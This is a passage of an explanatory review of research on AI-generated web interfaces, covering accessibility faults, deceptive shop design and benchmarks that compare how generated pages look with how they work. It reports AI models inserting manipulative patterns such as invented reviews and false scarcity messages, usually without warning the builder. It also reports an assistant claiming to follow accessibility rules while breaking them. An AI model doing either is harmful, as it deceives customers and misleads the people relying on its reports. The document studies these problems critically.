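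Lack of knowledge explains most of the results well. People made similar mistakes without Copilot, when they had no AI to overtrust. Only a quarter agreed that they trusted the accuracy of AI programming tools, while 13% disagreed and the rest were neutral.

That last figure is weaker evidence than it seems because it measures trust rather than reliance. In the second CodeA11y study, 70% of a similar group said they trusted the tools' accuracy, although the scale there also offered "slightly agree". Those who used plain Copilot still did badly on most tasks. Stated trust therefore does not seem to predict well who will miss an accessibility fault.

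The unfilled placeholders are harder to attribute to ignorance, because Copilot had explained what was missing and participants didn't need to know the WCAG to follow an instruction to replace a word. The researchers attributed the failure to overreliance, saying participants assumed the code was correct and complete. That would be a form of automation bias, but participants may also have skipped the explanation to save time or thought the description unimportant.

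A follow-up experiment could separate these explanations by giving half the developers an hour of accessibility training. If the trained developers caught the faults in their own code but missed the same faults in Copilot's, trust would be the more likely cause. It would also help to ask all the developers, before they submitted, whether a blind person could use the page. Their answers would distinguish those who wrongly believed the page was accessible from those who had never considered it.

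### An assistant with accessible defaults

The researchers then built CodeA11y, an extension to Copilot that did not depend on developers knowing what to ask for. One part wrote accessible code by default, on the assumption that the user knew nothing about accessibility. Another read an automated checker's error log and suggested fixes. A third reminded developers of steps they had to do themselves, such as replacing a placeholder.

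Twenty new participants, again students, did the same four tasks. Each used plain Copilot on one site and CodeA11y, disguised as "Codally", on the other. The scores below are averages on a scale from 0 (unacceptable) to 2 (good), with ten people per task in each condition.

| Requirement | Copilot | CodeA11y |
|---|---|---|
| Colour contrast | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Form labels | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Link text | 1.7 | 2.0 |
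| Text alternatives | 0.1 | 0.7 |

Mowar and colleagues report statistically significant gains for everything except link text, where Copilot already did well. Their p-values match a one-sided test, which can detect only improvement. On the stricter two-sided test, only the gain in form labels would be significant. The other gains are promising, but ten people per condition are too few to establish them.

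All three parts of CodeA11y were active at once, so the experiment can't show which one helped. The defaults seem the most likely reason, because the largest gain was in form labels, which the assistant could write by itself, while image descriptions, which needed a person's input, remained poor.

The reminders had a smaller effect. At first they were floating notices, which disappeared so quickly that some people missed them. After eight participants, the researchers switched to boxes that stayed until the user closed them. People read the first few, then began closing them without reading. Nobody submitted an empty image description with CodeA11y, but half still wrote uninformative ones.

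Defaults can also improve a page without its developer noticing. When the researchers asked about new coding practices, only four of the 20 participants mentioned accessibility. One remembered a hint about image descriptions and added, "But I don't think I implemented that." Participants found the assistant that produced better results about as satisfying and easy to use as the other one. But a developer who never notices accessibility labels may not realize when a different tool leaves them out. Some participants removed accessibility features while adjusting how the page looked.

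Better defaults reduce overtrust without changing developers' attitudes. If a tool properly labels the forms it generates, developers who assume those forms are fine will be right more often.

### Whether newer models do better unprompted

CodeA11y ran on GPT-4o, which is now an old model, but later tests have not found steady improvement in the accessibility of what models produce when nobody mentions it.

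In January 2026, AIMAC, a benchmark from the GAAD Foundation and the software company ServiceNow, compared the accessibility of pages that 37 models made in 28 categories. It weights each fault by severity, and a lower score is better. GPT 5.2 Pro came first with 2.77. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, then a new flagship, came last with 10.65, well behind a small model from Google's previous generation. Claude Opus 4.5 came 25th, while the smaller and cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 came 11th.

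Microsoft's *A11y LLM Eval report* covers eight models, most of them newer. Without accessibility guidance, they passed its automated checks in only 12% of 1,280 attempts. The best was GPT-5.4 Mini at 25%, ahead of the newer GPT-5.5 at 18%. Fairchild concludes in *AI-generated accessibility, an update* that newer models do not necessarily produce more accessible pages. GPT-5.2 scored 41% in an earlier run, but the prompts have since changed and the checks are stricter, so the lower scores in the current run do not show a decline.

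A page passed only if it met every check, so a page with one failure was scored the same as a page with many. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both had poor pass rates (18% and 6%), but GPT-5.5's pages averaged about 1.5 failures each, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's averaged ten. That difference would matter to someone choosing a tool.

*Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites* (Huq, Haider and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough and most recent test. The researchers had AI agents build 90 websites, which were course catalogues, meal planners and travel journals. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, and the prompts did not ask for accessibility. The researchers ran three automated checkers on each site at several points while a script used it, because some faults appear only after a visitor opens a menu or fills in a form.

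None of the 90 sites was fully accessible. They averaged 80 faulty elements each, and all had text with too little contrast. Yet 80 of the sites passed every functional test, so a builder who clicked through one of them fairly carefully with a mouse would probably have found that everything worked and missed the accessibility problems.

One catalogue site had a button with the visible text "EpochHistory, in context", but its name in the code was "Go to course catalog". Someone who controls a computer by voice might say the visible text and get no response. A sighted person using a mouse would not notice the mismatch.

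Accessibility came up in the agents' reasoning in 39 of the 81 runs where the researchers could read that reasoning, but no agent checked accessibility in any of the 90 runs. The choice of model made a significant difference to the scores, but higher reasoning effort did not.

Automated fault counts are only a rough guide to how hard a site is to use. Three blind testers reported between five and ten problems on a meal planner with 15 faulty elements, but only two or three on a travel site with 25. The most common fault was poor contrast, which affects people with low vision but not those who cannot see the page. The study did not recruit people with low vision.

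### Polish and poor contrast

Low contrast does not fit neatly with the idea that polish hides defects, because the fault is visible. A developer with good eyesight can easily read pale grey text on white and may think it elegant, and has to measure the contrast ratio to find that it is too low. Huq and colleagues often found low contrast in secondary text, helper text and buttons, where a single colour choice could spread through an otherwise polished site.

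AIMAC goes further and claims that as models get better at visual design, their pages will be either beautiful or accessible unless someone deliberately works to achieve both. That is plausible for color contrast, but the benchmark did not test the claim because it did not rate how the pages looked. Mbipom and Harper's older finding that visually clean pages tended to be more accessible suggests that the conflict is avoidable. Missing form labels are invisible and have no obvious connection with beauty.

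### AI pages and the web at large

AI-generated pages can have a high fault rate and still be no worse than what people would have built. Suh (2025) used GPT-4o and a Qwen model to regenerate the interface code of ten real web projects, then compared the results with the human originals. According to Huq and colleagues, this and other early studies found AI code slightly more accessible than human code, though still poor.

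AIMAC's *Technology and Computing* page shows a similar pattern. AI-generated pages in that category averaged 9.7 detected problems, compared with 41.8 on real websites. However, the two figures come from different checkers. Real home pages also tend to carry advertising, which WebAIM found to be among the strongest predictors of errors, and companies add clutter over the years that a newly generated page doesn't have.

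The web became less accessible in 2026. WebAIM found an average of 56.1 errors per home page, up from 51 the year before. According to the yearly figures that Ott compiled, the share of home pages with at least one detectable failure rose from 94.8% to 95.9%.

Gullo (2026), in *AI Is Breaking the Web Faster Than It's Fixing It*, writes that many practitioners blame vibe coding for the reversal, and that it wiped out six years of progress. The figures don't support the second claim. The failure rate returned to its 2024 level, still below the 97.8% of 2019, so the web lost about one year of progress.

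The first claim may be right, but nobody can test it properly yet. HTTP Archive, which tracks how websites are built, notes that there is no reliable way to tell whether AI helped make one. Home pages have also been growing more complex, and Cutmore lists this among the causes, along with reliance on AI, in *The WebAIM Million Report 2026*. But WebAIM had already measured a 7.1% rise in elements per page in the year to February 2025, and errors fell that year, so complexity alone doesn't explain the reversal either.

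### Instructions and built-in checks for current agents

Current models can produce much more accessible pages when given guidance. In Microsoft's tests, adding the line "All output MUST be accessible" raised the pass rate from 12% to 37%, and a longer set of basic instructions raised it to 60%. A "skill", a package of guidance that an agent loads when a task calls for it, raised it to 86% after the agent had reviewed its own work. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview passed only 8% of the time without guidance but did best of all the models when given the skill.

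Intopia (2026), an accessibility benchmark, also reports that every model in its latest test improved with a skill. The benchmark added Gemini 4 Neon on 3 December, and so far it tests only simple components.

These remedies have drawbacks. Fairchild calculates that the review step used about 5.5 times as much input text as working without guidance. Huq and colleagues found a more serious problem when they rebuilt 24 of their sites with a general accessibility skill. Accessibility scores rose from 88 to 92 out of 100, but the share of functional tests that the sites passed fell from 97% to 78%. A narrower skill, with scripts for measuring contrast, improved accessibility about as much but reduced functional correctness by only three points. Neither skill produced a fully accessible site.

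Some repairs also introduced new faults. Agents with the general skill added longer hidden names to buttons without keeping the visible wording, which may help screen reader users but creates the same voice-control problem as the catalogue button. For builders, this means retesting the whole site after an accessibility fix, including the parts that worked before.

An agent's assurance that it has followed instructions does not replace checking its work. In *AI Can Write Accessible Code. Can You Trust It?*, Steenhout (2026) describes an assistant that acknowledged a set of accessibility rules, explained why they mattered and then broke them. Getting an acceptable result sometimes took eight or nine rounds of corrections. This is the experience of one accessibility specialist who openly opposes generative AI, but a builder without that expertise might have accepted the first assurance.

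Instructions also help only if somebody thinks to add them, and none of Mowar's first 16 participants did. Huq and colleagues therefore recommend that coding agents load accessibility guidance and run the checks by default. Some gaps would remain, because a tool may have no information about why a photo is on the page. Mowar and colleagues suggest having the assistant ask "can you describe what's in this image?" instead of requesting "alternative text". The dental practice's owner could answer that question without knowing what a screen reader is.

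## Generated shop pages that manipulate customers without the builder noticing

Deceptive design uses interface patterns that steer users against their own interests, such as a sale timer that restarts whenever it reaches zero. Harry Brignull named these "dark patterns" in 2010. Unlike a missing form label, they are usually visible in a preview, but a builder still has to recognise what is wrong with them.

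Two studies have tested whether AI models add such patterns to online shops when nobody asks for them. Both used a classification that Colin Gray and colleagues compiled from 11 academic and regulatory sources. *Deception at Scale* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes the classification's five main strategies.

| Strategy | How it works | Example from a shop |
|---|---|---|
| Interface interference | The design pushes people towards one choice | A large red "Yes, sign me up" button sits above a pale "No thanks" |
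| Forced action | People have to do something extra before they can continue | A membership form covers the shopping cart and has no close button |
| Social engineering | The page plays on social pressure or common biases | A message reads "Only 2 left" when the warehouse is full |
| Sneaking | The page hides or delays important information | A shoe has a five-star rating, but the page leaves out that only two people rated it |
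| Obstruction | The page makes a task needlessly difficult | The cart has no way to remove an item |

Persuasion is often hard to distinguish from deception. Mathur, Acar and colleagues point out in *Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019) that most features that encourage impulse buying, such as extra photos of a product, are not dark patterns. The message "Only 2 left" is useful if it is true, but a false one looks the same in a preview, so the builder has to check the stock to know whether it is deceptive.

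### Twenty pages for an invented shoe shop

In *Create a Fear of Missing Out*, Krauß, McGill and colleagues (2025) asked 20 people to build pages for a fictitious shop with the free version of ChatGPT (GPT-4o). The shop sold well-known sneaker brands and its own model, "The Schu". Ten people made a product overview, then asked ChatGPT for two rounds of changes to sell more of the shop's own shoe. The other ten made a checkout with a newsletter sign-up, then asked for two rounds of changes to get more sign-ups.

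The researchers wanted ChatGPT to make the design decisions, so participants could not edit the code and had to keep their requests neutral. Requests could not name a page element (such as a button), ask for a particular design change (such as making something bigger) or use words like "force". The researchers dropped submissions that broke these rules.

Only six of the 20 first versions contained a deceptive pattern, but all 20 final versions did, with an average of five and a maximum of nine. Product pages averaged six and checkouts three. Discounts were the most common pattern (18 instances), followed by elements made to stand out (17), testimonials (11) and limited-time messages (11). One of the worst pages combined invented reviews, low-stock messages and a table that compared The Schu's exact price with a vague range for its rivals.

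The jump between versions suggests that the patterns came from the request for more sales rather than the request for a shop. But the study had no group that asked for other changes, such as clearer text, so it can't rule out that repeated revision of any kind adds these patterns.

The prompts were also "neutral" only about the method, not the aim. One participant asked ChatGPT to make people "more tempted to sign up". A human designer given the same brief might well have added a discount too.

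The average of five depends on a broad definition. Of the 101 instances in the final pages, 30 belong to four types that Krauß and colleagues added to Gray's list and call arguable. These include discounts and placing the shop's own shoe first, which many people would consider ordinary selling. Without the four types, the average would be about 3.5.

The invented reviews are a clearer problem. ChatGPT had no real reviews to use, but it wrote finished testimonials rather than leaving a box marked "customer review goes here". In one conversation it suggested changing the text to reflect actual feedback "if available". Unlike an empty box, a finished testimonial doesn't remind the builder that something is missing. This is probably where polish matters most for deceptive design, although the study did not test pages with visible gaps.

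### Almost no warnings

Sixteen of the 20 conversations contained no warning. In another, ChatGPT suggested ticking the newsletter box in advance and added that this needed careful handling "to avoid negative reactions". The other three contained only faint hints of a warning, such as a mention of loyalty points that were "imaginary for now".

Yet ChatGPT described these methods in its replies. It told one participant that its changes used "psychological triggers like urgency, scarcity, social proof". It suggested that another add a countdown timer or a message such as "Only a few left!" to create a fear of missing out, which gave the paper its title. Participants could therefore learn what the page was meant to do to customers without inspecting any code, but they had to read the reply and see a problem with it.

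Krauß and colleagues reran five participants' requests on two other models. Across the five final pages, Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced 22 patterns and Gemini 1.5 Flash five, compared with 30 for ChatGPT. Gemini sometimes described changes without making them, so its low count may not reflect better judgement. Claude gave one explicit warning about law and ethics, after adding what it called "several aggressive tactics" to the page.

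### What the builders thought of their pages

On a five-step scale from novice to expert, 17 of the 20 participants rated themselves competent or better at web development, and 15 did so for technology ethics. They rated themselves lower on deceptive design, where 15 said they were novices or advanced beginners.

Seventeen participants were satisfied or very satisfied with their pages. They talked mainly about how the page looked, whether it worked and how well ChatGPT had handled the task. The two who were dissatisfied complained about a design that was not modern enough, choices they disliked and things that were broken, but neither mentioned manipulation.

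The researchers then asked participants directly about the morality of the design. Nine rated it positively, five neutrally and six negatively. Only four of those six gave reasons related to customers, such as fake reviews, needless urgency and flashing offers that made the newsletter hard to decline.

Few of them blamed ChatGPT. Seventeen said the person who had used it to make the page should be responsible for its consequences, and two said the shop owner should be.

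### Misled by the finish, or content with the result

Participants may have accepted these pages because they could not recognise the patterns, because they shared the shop owner's aims, or because the finished look reassured them.

Participants who rated their knowledge of deceptive design as competent or better raised concerns about customers at the same rate as the rest, one of five compared with three of 15. The low self-ratings still fit a lack of knowledge, and with such small groups, knowledge could help a good deal without it showing here. The builder of one of the pages with nine patterns rated their knowledge of deceptive design as proficient. Another participant with the same rating recognised the problem and accepted it, mentioning that the page invented reviews but calling it "legitimate" to promote the shop's own shoe.

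Shared aims better explain this case and several others. The scenario told participants that the shop had hired them to increase sales. One participant was very satisfied because they didn't think they could manipulate customers any further. Another said the design was "good for business" but created unneeded urgency for customers. However, Krauß and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have been more relaxed about manipulation than they would be at work, because the shop was invented and no customer could lose money.

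The evidence that polished looks misled anyone is the weakest of the three. Participants commented on looks first, but they were asked how satisfied they were with "the resulting design", so most people would have started there. Nobody saw a rough version of the same page for comparison. Lin argues in *Vibe-Coding or Vibe-Shifting?* that polished looks can cause automation bias and lead designers to overlook subtle ethical flaws, but the paper is a plan for a study and has no results to support this.

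A fairly simple experiment could separate the explanations. Researchers would show each person a plain or polished version of the same shop page and ask them to review it either for the shop or as a customer. Everyone would list whatever might mislead a buyer and say whether they would publish the page. If customers found many more problems than people reviewing for the shop, the main reason reviewers miss problems would be that they share the shop's aims. If both groups missed most of the problems, lack of knowledge would be a more likely reason. Polish would matter if the plain page drew more objections than the polished one.

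The question about publishing is important because Krauß and colleagues did not ask it, nor did they ask whether participants thought their page was legal. Someone who assumes a generated shop must be lawful is overtrusting the tool, while someone who notices a fake review and keeps it may have judged the tool correctly but cares too little about customers. A warning might help the first person but would probably help the second less.

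### An audit of 1,080 shop components

Chen and colleagues (not the team that compared polished and rough screens) tested models on a larger scale, without builders. They had four models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1, Grok 3 Beta and DeepSeek-V3) generate 15 components of an online shop, such as a search panel, a cart and a form for cancelling a membership. Each model made each component six times under each of three sets of instructions, for a total of 1,080 components.

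One set of instructions had no stated priority. Another listed nine business goals, such as maximising sales and keeping people on the site longer. The last listed seven user goals, such as clear feedback and efficient tasks.

The models also had to explain why each component looked as it did, what made it appear and what a visitor could do with it. Four people with a background in interaction design then labelled the components, with three judging each one. A pattern counted only if at least two of them found it. They disagreed a lot at first and had to write stricter definitions. Their final agreement averaged 0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

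Overall, 55.8% of the components had at least one deceptive pattern and 30.6% had two or more. The share with at least one was 52.5% when no priority was stated, but business goals raised it to 68.3% and user goals lowered it to 46.7%. Only the increase was statistically significant.

The user goals may have helped so little because they were about usability. A bright, obvious "Buy now" button with no distracting alternatives is easy to use but also steers the customer. Chen and colleagues saw models generate sales banners in loud colours, with high visibility as the stated justification.

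The type of component affected how often deceptive patterns appeared much more than the instructions did. All 72 banners for current deals contained a deceptive pattern, as did 95.8% of membership sign-ups and 81.9% of cancellation forms. Search panels (5.6%) and order tracking (6.9%) rarely did. A builder with limited time should therefore check the places where customers are asked for money, personal details or a commitment.

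Some of the labels are debatable. Colour accounted for 226 of the 1,061 instances, often because a model had explained that a red button would "create urgency or excitement". The same button might not have been labelled if the model had explained it more neutrally, even though customers never see the explanation. A missing privacy policy is a more serious fault, and more than 66% of membership sign-ups lacked one, but on a real site the policy might be elsewhere on the page.

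The audit could also have missed patterns. The components had no JavaScript to make them interactive, so the annotators could not check whether a timer restarted. Invented testimonials were common in the pages that Krauß and colleagues collected but did not appear in this audit, probably because a single component has less room for them.

### Whether the AI or the trade is at fault

Online shops manipulated customers long before AI could build them. Mathur and colleagues ran an automated search of about 11,000 shopping sites in 2019. In January 2023, consumer authorities in 25 European countries released the results of a check of 399 online shops for fake countdown timers, designs that steered customers, and hidden information, according to the European Commission's *Consumer protection* (2023). The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) describes an international review of 642 sites and apps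 that sold subscriptions, carried out in early 2024.

| Source | What the researchers examined | Share with at least one pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Mathur and colleagues | Text on a sample of product pages from about 11,000 shops | 11.1% |
| European Commission | 399 shops, for three kinds of pattern | 37% |
| FTC | 642 subscription sites and apps, for any possible pattern | Nearly 76% |
| Chen and colleagues | 360 AI-generated components, no stated priority | 52.5% |
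| Krauß and colleagues | 20 AI-generated pages after two requests for more sales or sign-ups | 100% |

The figures for existing sites vary so much with the method that they can't show whether AI is worse. The units also differ, because a whole shop has many components. If half of all components contained a pattern, almost every shop would have at least one. But the 11.1% is a minimum, because the search covered only the text on some pages.

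Chen and colleagues compare their results directly with Mathur's data. Interface interference made up 63.2% of the patterns in AI-generated components but 5.6% on existing sites, where social engineering accounted for 91%. They conclude that models rely more on visual presentation, while human designers use such tactics sparingly. This doesn't follow, because Mathur's search could not detect patterns that depend on colour or style, so it would have missed most of the bright buttons that Chen's annotators counted. A fair test would give human designers the same instructions and have the same annotators judge all the components without knowing who made them.

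The models probably learned these patterns from existing shop pages, since their training data includes many of them. Even before AI, a shop could acquire a deceptive pattern without designing it. Mathur and colleagues found 22 companies that supplied ready-made dark patterns, two of which openly advertised deceptive messages. A shop owner who installed a tool for fake sales messages probably knew what it did, but ChatGPT can produce similar messages in response to a request that mentions only higher sales.

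### Instructions that state human values

In a second study, Chen and colleagues tested three more instructions on 216 new components of six kinds. They used the two models that had produced the most and the fewest deceptive components, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. One instruction only told the model to avoid deceptive or manipulative patterns, and another described what such patterns do. The third listed 12 human values, such as protecting users' privacy and economic interests, obtaining informed consent and helping people feel calm and in control.

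| Instruction | Components with a deceptive pattern (of 72) |
|---|---|
| User goals (from the first study) | 56.9% |
| No stated priority (from the first study) | 54.2% |
| Avoid deceptive patterns | 48.6% |
| Definition of deceptive patterns | 45.8% |
| Human values | 38.9% |

The instruction to prioritize human values worked best, but the differences between the five instructions were not statistically significant (p = 0.21). Compared with stating no priority, it gave a drop of 15.3 percentage points. If each component is independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from a rise of about 1 point to a drop of 31, so the result is promising but could still be due to chance.

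All of the improvement came from Gemini, whose deceptive components fell from 22 of 36 to 11. With or without the values, 17 of DeepSeek's 36 components were deceptive. A builder can't assume an instruction that works on one model will work on another.

The values may have helped because they described what the models should do, not only what to avoid. The models' explanations linked informed consent to replacing "Buy Now" with "View Details", and calm to neutral colours. The list also included disclosing what data the shop collects, which addresses the missing privacy policies. So some of the gain probably comes from fixing a real fault, and some from toning down colours that many people would not call deceptive.

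The study did not combine the values with a sales target, as a real shop would need to. A model told both to maximise sales and to respect customers' autonomy has to trade one off against the other, and nobody has measured how it does this or how much revenue the shop would lose. These unknowns matter for adoption because an owner who shares the aims of Krauß's participants has little reason to add the values voluntarily.

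As with accessibility, fixing manipulative design depends on somebody thinking to do it. Chen and colleagues suggest that providers build the values into their tools by default and show a short checklist when a user requests a high-risk part such as a deal banner. Asking a model to clean up a finished page is less reliable. In an experiment they cite, GPT-4o was told to make website elements less manipulative. It removed the suspect code in 45% of cases and sometimes added new deceptive elements.

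Krauß and colleagues used models from 2024, and Chen's audit used models from late 2024 and the first half of 2025. Current models may warn users more often or invent fewer reviews, but they may also be better at persuasion, so neither study gives a reliable rate for a shop built today. Lin's planned audit would be closer to current practice because it covers tools people use to build whole interfaces: v0, the programming tool Cursor and the website builder Framer AI. It would compare 600 designs made from neutral, business-oriented, creative and openly manipulative requests. The plan appeared in June 2026, before any results.

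### Legal responsibility

EU consumer law holds the trader responsible for the shop. When the European Commission released the results for the 399 shops, it announced that national authorities would contact the traders concerned to have their sites corrected. The Commission's *Making your online experience fairer* (2026) introduces a proposed Digital Fairness Act. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the act would ban traders from designing or operating online interfaces likely to deceive or manipulate consumers.

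The proposal is not yet law, but it would cover false claims that a product is almost sold out, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026). ChatGPT put low-stock messages into several of the shoe shop's pages. Krauß and colleagues judge that several of the generated patterns broke existing European law, especially the fake reviews and comments. They warn that developers who use such designs without checking them could face legal consequences.

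## Benchmarks that compare how generated interfaces look with how they work

Good looks can lead builders to overtrust a page only if it looks better than it works. Researchers can test for this gap with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI models, by scoring each generated interface separately for looks and behaviour. Older benchmarks for interface code mostly scored how closely the result resembled a picture. Several from 2026 score both, and most of them show that the interfaces look much better than they work, though the size of the gap is less certain than the headline numbers make it seem.

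### Dashboards with the wrong data

*MV-Bench* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on dashboards, which are pages where several charts share data and respond to one another. Clicking one clinic in a bar chart might filter a line chart of appointments. The researchers started from dashboards made in Tableau, a commercial charting program, because a Tableau file records which data field each chart uses and what each click should do. They converted 92 of these into web pages and recombined the parts to reach 1,048 dashboards, with an average of 4.4 charts each. The published scores come from 103 of them.

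Each model received a screenshot, the data and a list of the required interactions, and had one attempt at writing the code. Zhao and colleagues scored the pages that ran in three ways:

- Layout: an average of four measures of resemblance to the original, from pixel differences to the arrangement of components.
- Data: the share of values in each chart, such as bar heights and axis labels, that match the original.
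- Interaction: the share of scripted actions, such as clicking a point, after which the other charts change as they should.

| Model | Layout | Data | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 75.45% | 21.71% | 11.68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.89% | 21.43% | 10.77% |
| Qwen3.5 Plus | 76.42% | 17.81% | 7.68% |
| GPT-5.4 | 69.92% | 8.87% | 7.02% |
| GLM 4.6V | 67.86% | 0.90% | 0.00% |

An invented example shows how a chart can look right and plot the wrong field. Suppose a dental practice wants a chart of cancelled appointments per month, and its data has one column for bookings and another for cancellations. The generated code might contain this line:

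```js
.attr("height", d => chartHeight - y(d.bookings))
```

The line sets the height of each bar from the bookings column, but the chart still has the title "Cancellations by month", twelve neat bars and a sensible axis. The practice's owner would probably wonder about 400 cancellations in March, but a freelancer building the dashboard for her might not. Asking the tool what the chart shows isn't a reliable check either, since a tool's explanation can differ from what it built.

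Zhao and colleagues often saw models make this kind of mistake. Some charts used the wrong field, and others showed plausible bars whose values appeared nowhere in the data. They attribute this to the screenshot, which shows the layout directly but leaves the model to work out how the data connects to each chart. But the models were also given the data and the list of interactions, so they did not lack information.

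When the researchers passed error messages back to the models for up to three rounds of repairs, more pages ran, but Kimi's data score rose only to 25.08% and its interaction score slipped to 10.56%. This makes sense because a mistake such as plotting bookings under the wrong title doesn't produce an error message.

The scores may still be harsher than users would be. All the models had to use D3, a programming library in which developers connect charts by hand. Other charting languages can express the same connections in much less code, but Zhao and colleagues did not test them. A correct chart might also lose marks on the data score if its axis labels were spaced differently from the original's.

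### Why the two scores cannot be subtracted

Kimi's layout score of 75% measures how closely its dashboards resemble the correct answers. Two quite different dashboards can resemble each other a fair amount if both have a white background and a row of charts, so the 64-point gap between this score and Kimi's 12% for function is not a direct measure of how far appearance exceeds function. A perfect layout score may also be out of reach. When Zhao and colleagues compared their own converted dashboards, which serve as the correct answers, with the Tableau originals, they got about 0.70 and 0.68 out of 1 on two of the same measures. A layout score of 75% may therefore be close to the best realistic result, or it may reflect a mediocre copy.

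The same problem affects WebIGBench, the benchmark in Wu, Dong and colleagues' *Benchmarking Multimodal LLMs on Code Generation for Complex Interactive Webpages* (2026). It contains 103 pages from real websites. A model is given a series of screenshots of someone using a page and must write a working copy. An AI agent then tries to do the same task on the copy, such as typing a search, pressing Enter and opening a result. The tasks average about 8.5 actions.

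The six models in the test had visual similarity scores of 0.71 to 0.79 and task success rates of 0.23 to 0.52. Both run from 0 to 1 here, which makes them look comparable. The similarity score comes from CLIP, a model that turns an image into a list of numbers so that images with similar content get similar lists. For two images with lists *a* and *b*, the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

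similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Wu and colleagues averaged the similarity score over the steps that the agent matched, whereas the success rate is the proportion of tasks that it finished. Subtracting the success rate of 0.35 from the similarity of 0.75 is meaningless, because that score does not mean that three-quarters of the pages looked right.

The gap looks quite different when measured with other figures from the same runs. When the researchers compared the whole series of screenshots, including steps the agent never reached, similarity fell to between 0.34 and 0.59. Success also requires every action to work. If each action on a page has an independent 90% chance of working, the chance that 8.5 of them all work is 0.9^8.5, or about 41%. The share of individual actions that the agent completed was 0.47 to 0.75, well above the success rates. Selective use of these figures could therefore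 support the claim that the pages worked better than they looked.

A different comparison in the same paper is more convincing, because it keeps to one scale at a time. Wu and colleagues ran every model again with a written list of the user's actions added to the screenshots. GPT-5's success rate nearly doubled, from 0.31 to 0.60, while its visual similarity went from 0.71 to 0.70. Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate rose from 0.52 to 0.70 and its similarity stayed at about 0.79. So the looks barely changed while many more of the pages worked, and average appearance would not have told anyone which batch to trust. (GLM-4.5V, one of the weaker models, gained nothing from the list.)

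Among 959 failed runs, only 2.1% involved a control that appeared on the page and did nothing. In 45.4%, the agent could not find the element it needed, often because the model had never made it. A developer would notice a missing filter menu when trying to filter a list, but perhaps not when looking at the opening screen. A simple program categorized the failures by sorting an AI's comments on each one, and its categories matched those chosen by human readers in 42 of 50 cases.

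### Apps that look alike and work differently

*UI2App* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test because the models had to guess what each control was for. Six models received 600 screenshots of 95 apps, with no description of how anything should behave. The benchmark scores looks from 0 to 100 by matching the text, size, position and colour of each block on the page. The interaction score, also out of 100, covers seven kinds of behaviour, such as opening a menu, searching a list or keeping items in a shopping cart when the user moves to another page. Behaviour that is harder to build counts for more.

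An AI model, GPT-6 Luna, graded the interactions from the code and screenshots without using the apps, which is a weakness in a test of behaviour. But people did use the apps in a subset of 45, and their scores gave the same ranking of the six models.

The figures below leave out apps that would not run even after repairs, since a builder would notice those at once.

| Model | Apps that ran | Looks | Interaction |
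|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 71.3 | 36.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 76.8% | 72.2 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3.5 | 82.1% | 71.3 | 18.7 |
| GLM-4.6V | 52.6% | 63.0 | 8.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 97.9% | 74.8 | 8.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.2% | 70.7 | 8.3 |

Five of the six models score within about four points of each other on looks, but their interaction scores differ more than fourfold. Gemini scores highest on looks and ties for the lowest score on interaction. (If apps that did not run count as zero, Gemini gets 73.2 for looks and 8.1 for interaction, and Claude gets 71.3 and 36.8.) This is among the clearest evidence available that appearance is a poor guide for choosing among capable models.

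One of the apps included a text editor. The screenshot showed a toolbar with buttons for bold, italics, lists and links above an empty page. GPT-5.4's version looked right, but users couldn't type on the page, and the toolbar buttons were only pictures. Claude, Qwen and Kimi all produced a page that users could type on, and Kimi also connected the toolbar.

A single keystroke would reveal that fault, but one in another app's shopping cart was harder to notice. When a tester added a T-shirt to the cart in GPT-5.4's version, the counter at the top of the page changed to 1, but the cart page still said the cart was empty because it never read the list of items. A builder who clicked "Add to Cart", saw the counter change and went on to the next feature would have missed the fault. Gemini's version worked less well, but its fault was easier to notice because the counter did not change at all.

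The low scores reflect poor guesses about intentions as well as poor programming, because the models were asked to produce an app that reproduced the screenshots and were not told that the editor should accept text. A human developer given the same pictures might also deliver a mock-up, or ask what the client wanted. The ability to guess is still worth testing, since people often give design tools short requests that leave most of the behaviour unstated.

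### Faults that show

Some evidence points the other way. In *WebCompass*, Lei, Che and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent open generated websites in a real browser, use them and write small tests for each requirement. The agent scored each site on whether it ran, whether it met the specification and how good its design was. The ten models tested included Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5.2.

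Lei and colleagues found visual faults throughout, even in code that ran correctly. Weaker models left out features or produced code with errors. Stronger models made fewer of these mistakes, so layout and styling problems made up a larger share of their remaining faults. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 69.0 for meeting the specification and 62.3 for design, and GPT-5.2 scored 60.2 and 55.9.

The paper also describes visual quality as the lowest score for all ten models, both on new sites and on edits to existing ones. Its figures support this for edits, but on new sites eight of the ten models, including Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored higher on design than on the specification. Claude Opus 4.5 was the grader and also ranked first overall, although the scores it gave new sites correlated closely with human ones (0.93).

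If visible faults do become a larger share of the total, a builder who looks only at the preview will catch a larger share of them all, which would reduce overtrust. It might also create a subtler kind of overtrust, because a builder who hasn't seen a broken form in months may stop testing forms. This is speculation, since *WebCompass* did not study builders.

How well a generated site meets its specification depends at least as much on the difficulty of the task as on the model. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 89.8 for meeting the specification on easy sites and 37.6 on hard ones. A founder who has made a few simple pages with a tool, all of which worked, has reason to trust it with simple pages. She would be overtrusting it if she expected a booking system with payments and staff accounts to work as well.

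In *ArtifactsBench* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), models that scored well on what the user sees also tended to score well on code. The benchmark tested more than 30 models from 2025 and earlier on 1,825 tasks, such as small web apps, games and simulations. Half the criteria concerned what the user sees, and the other half concerned the code.

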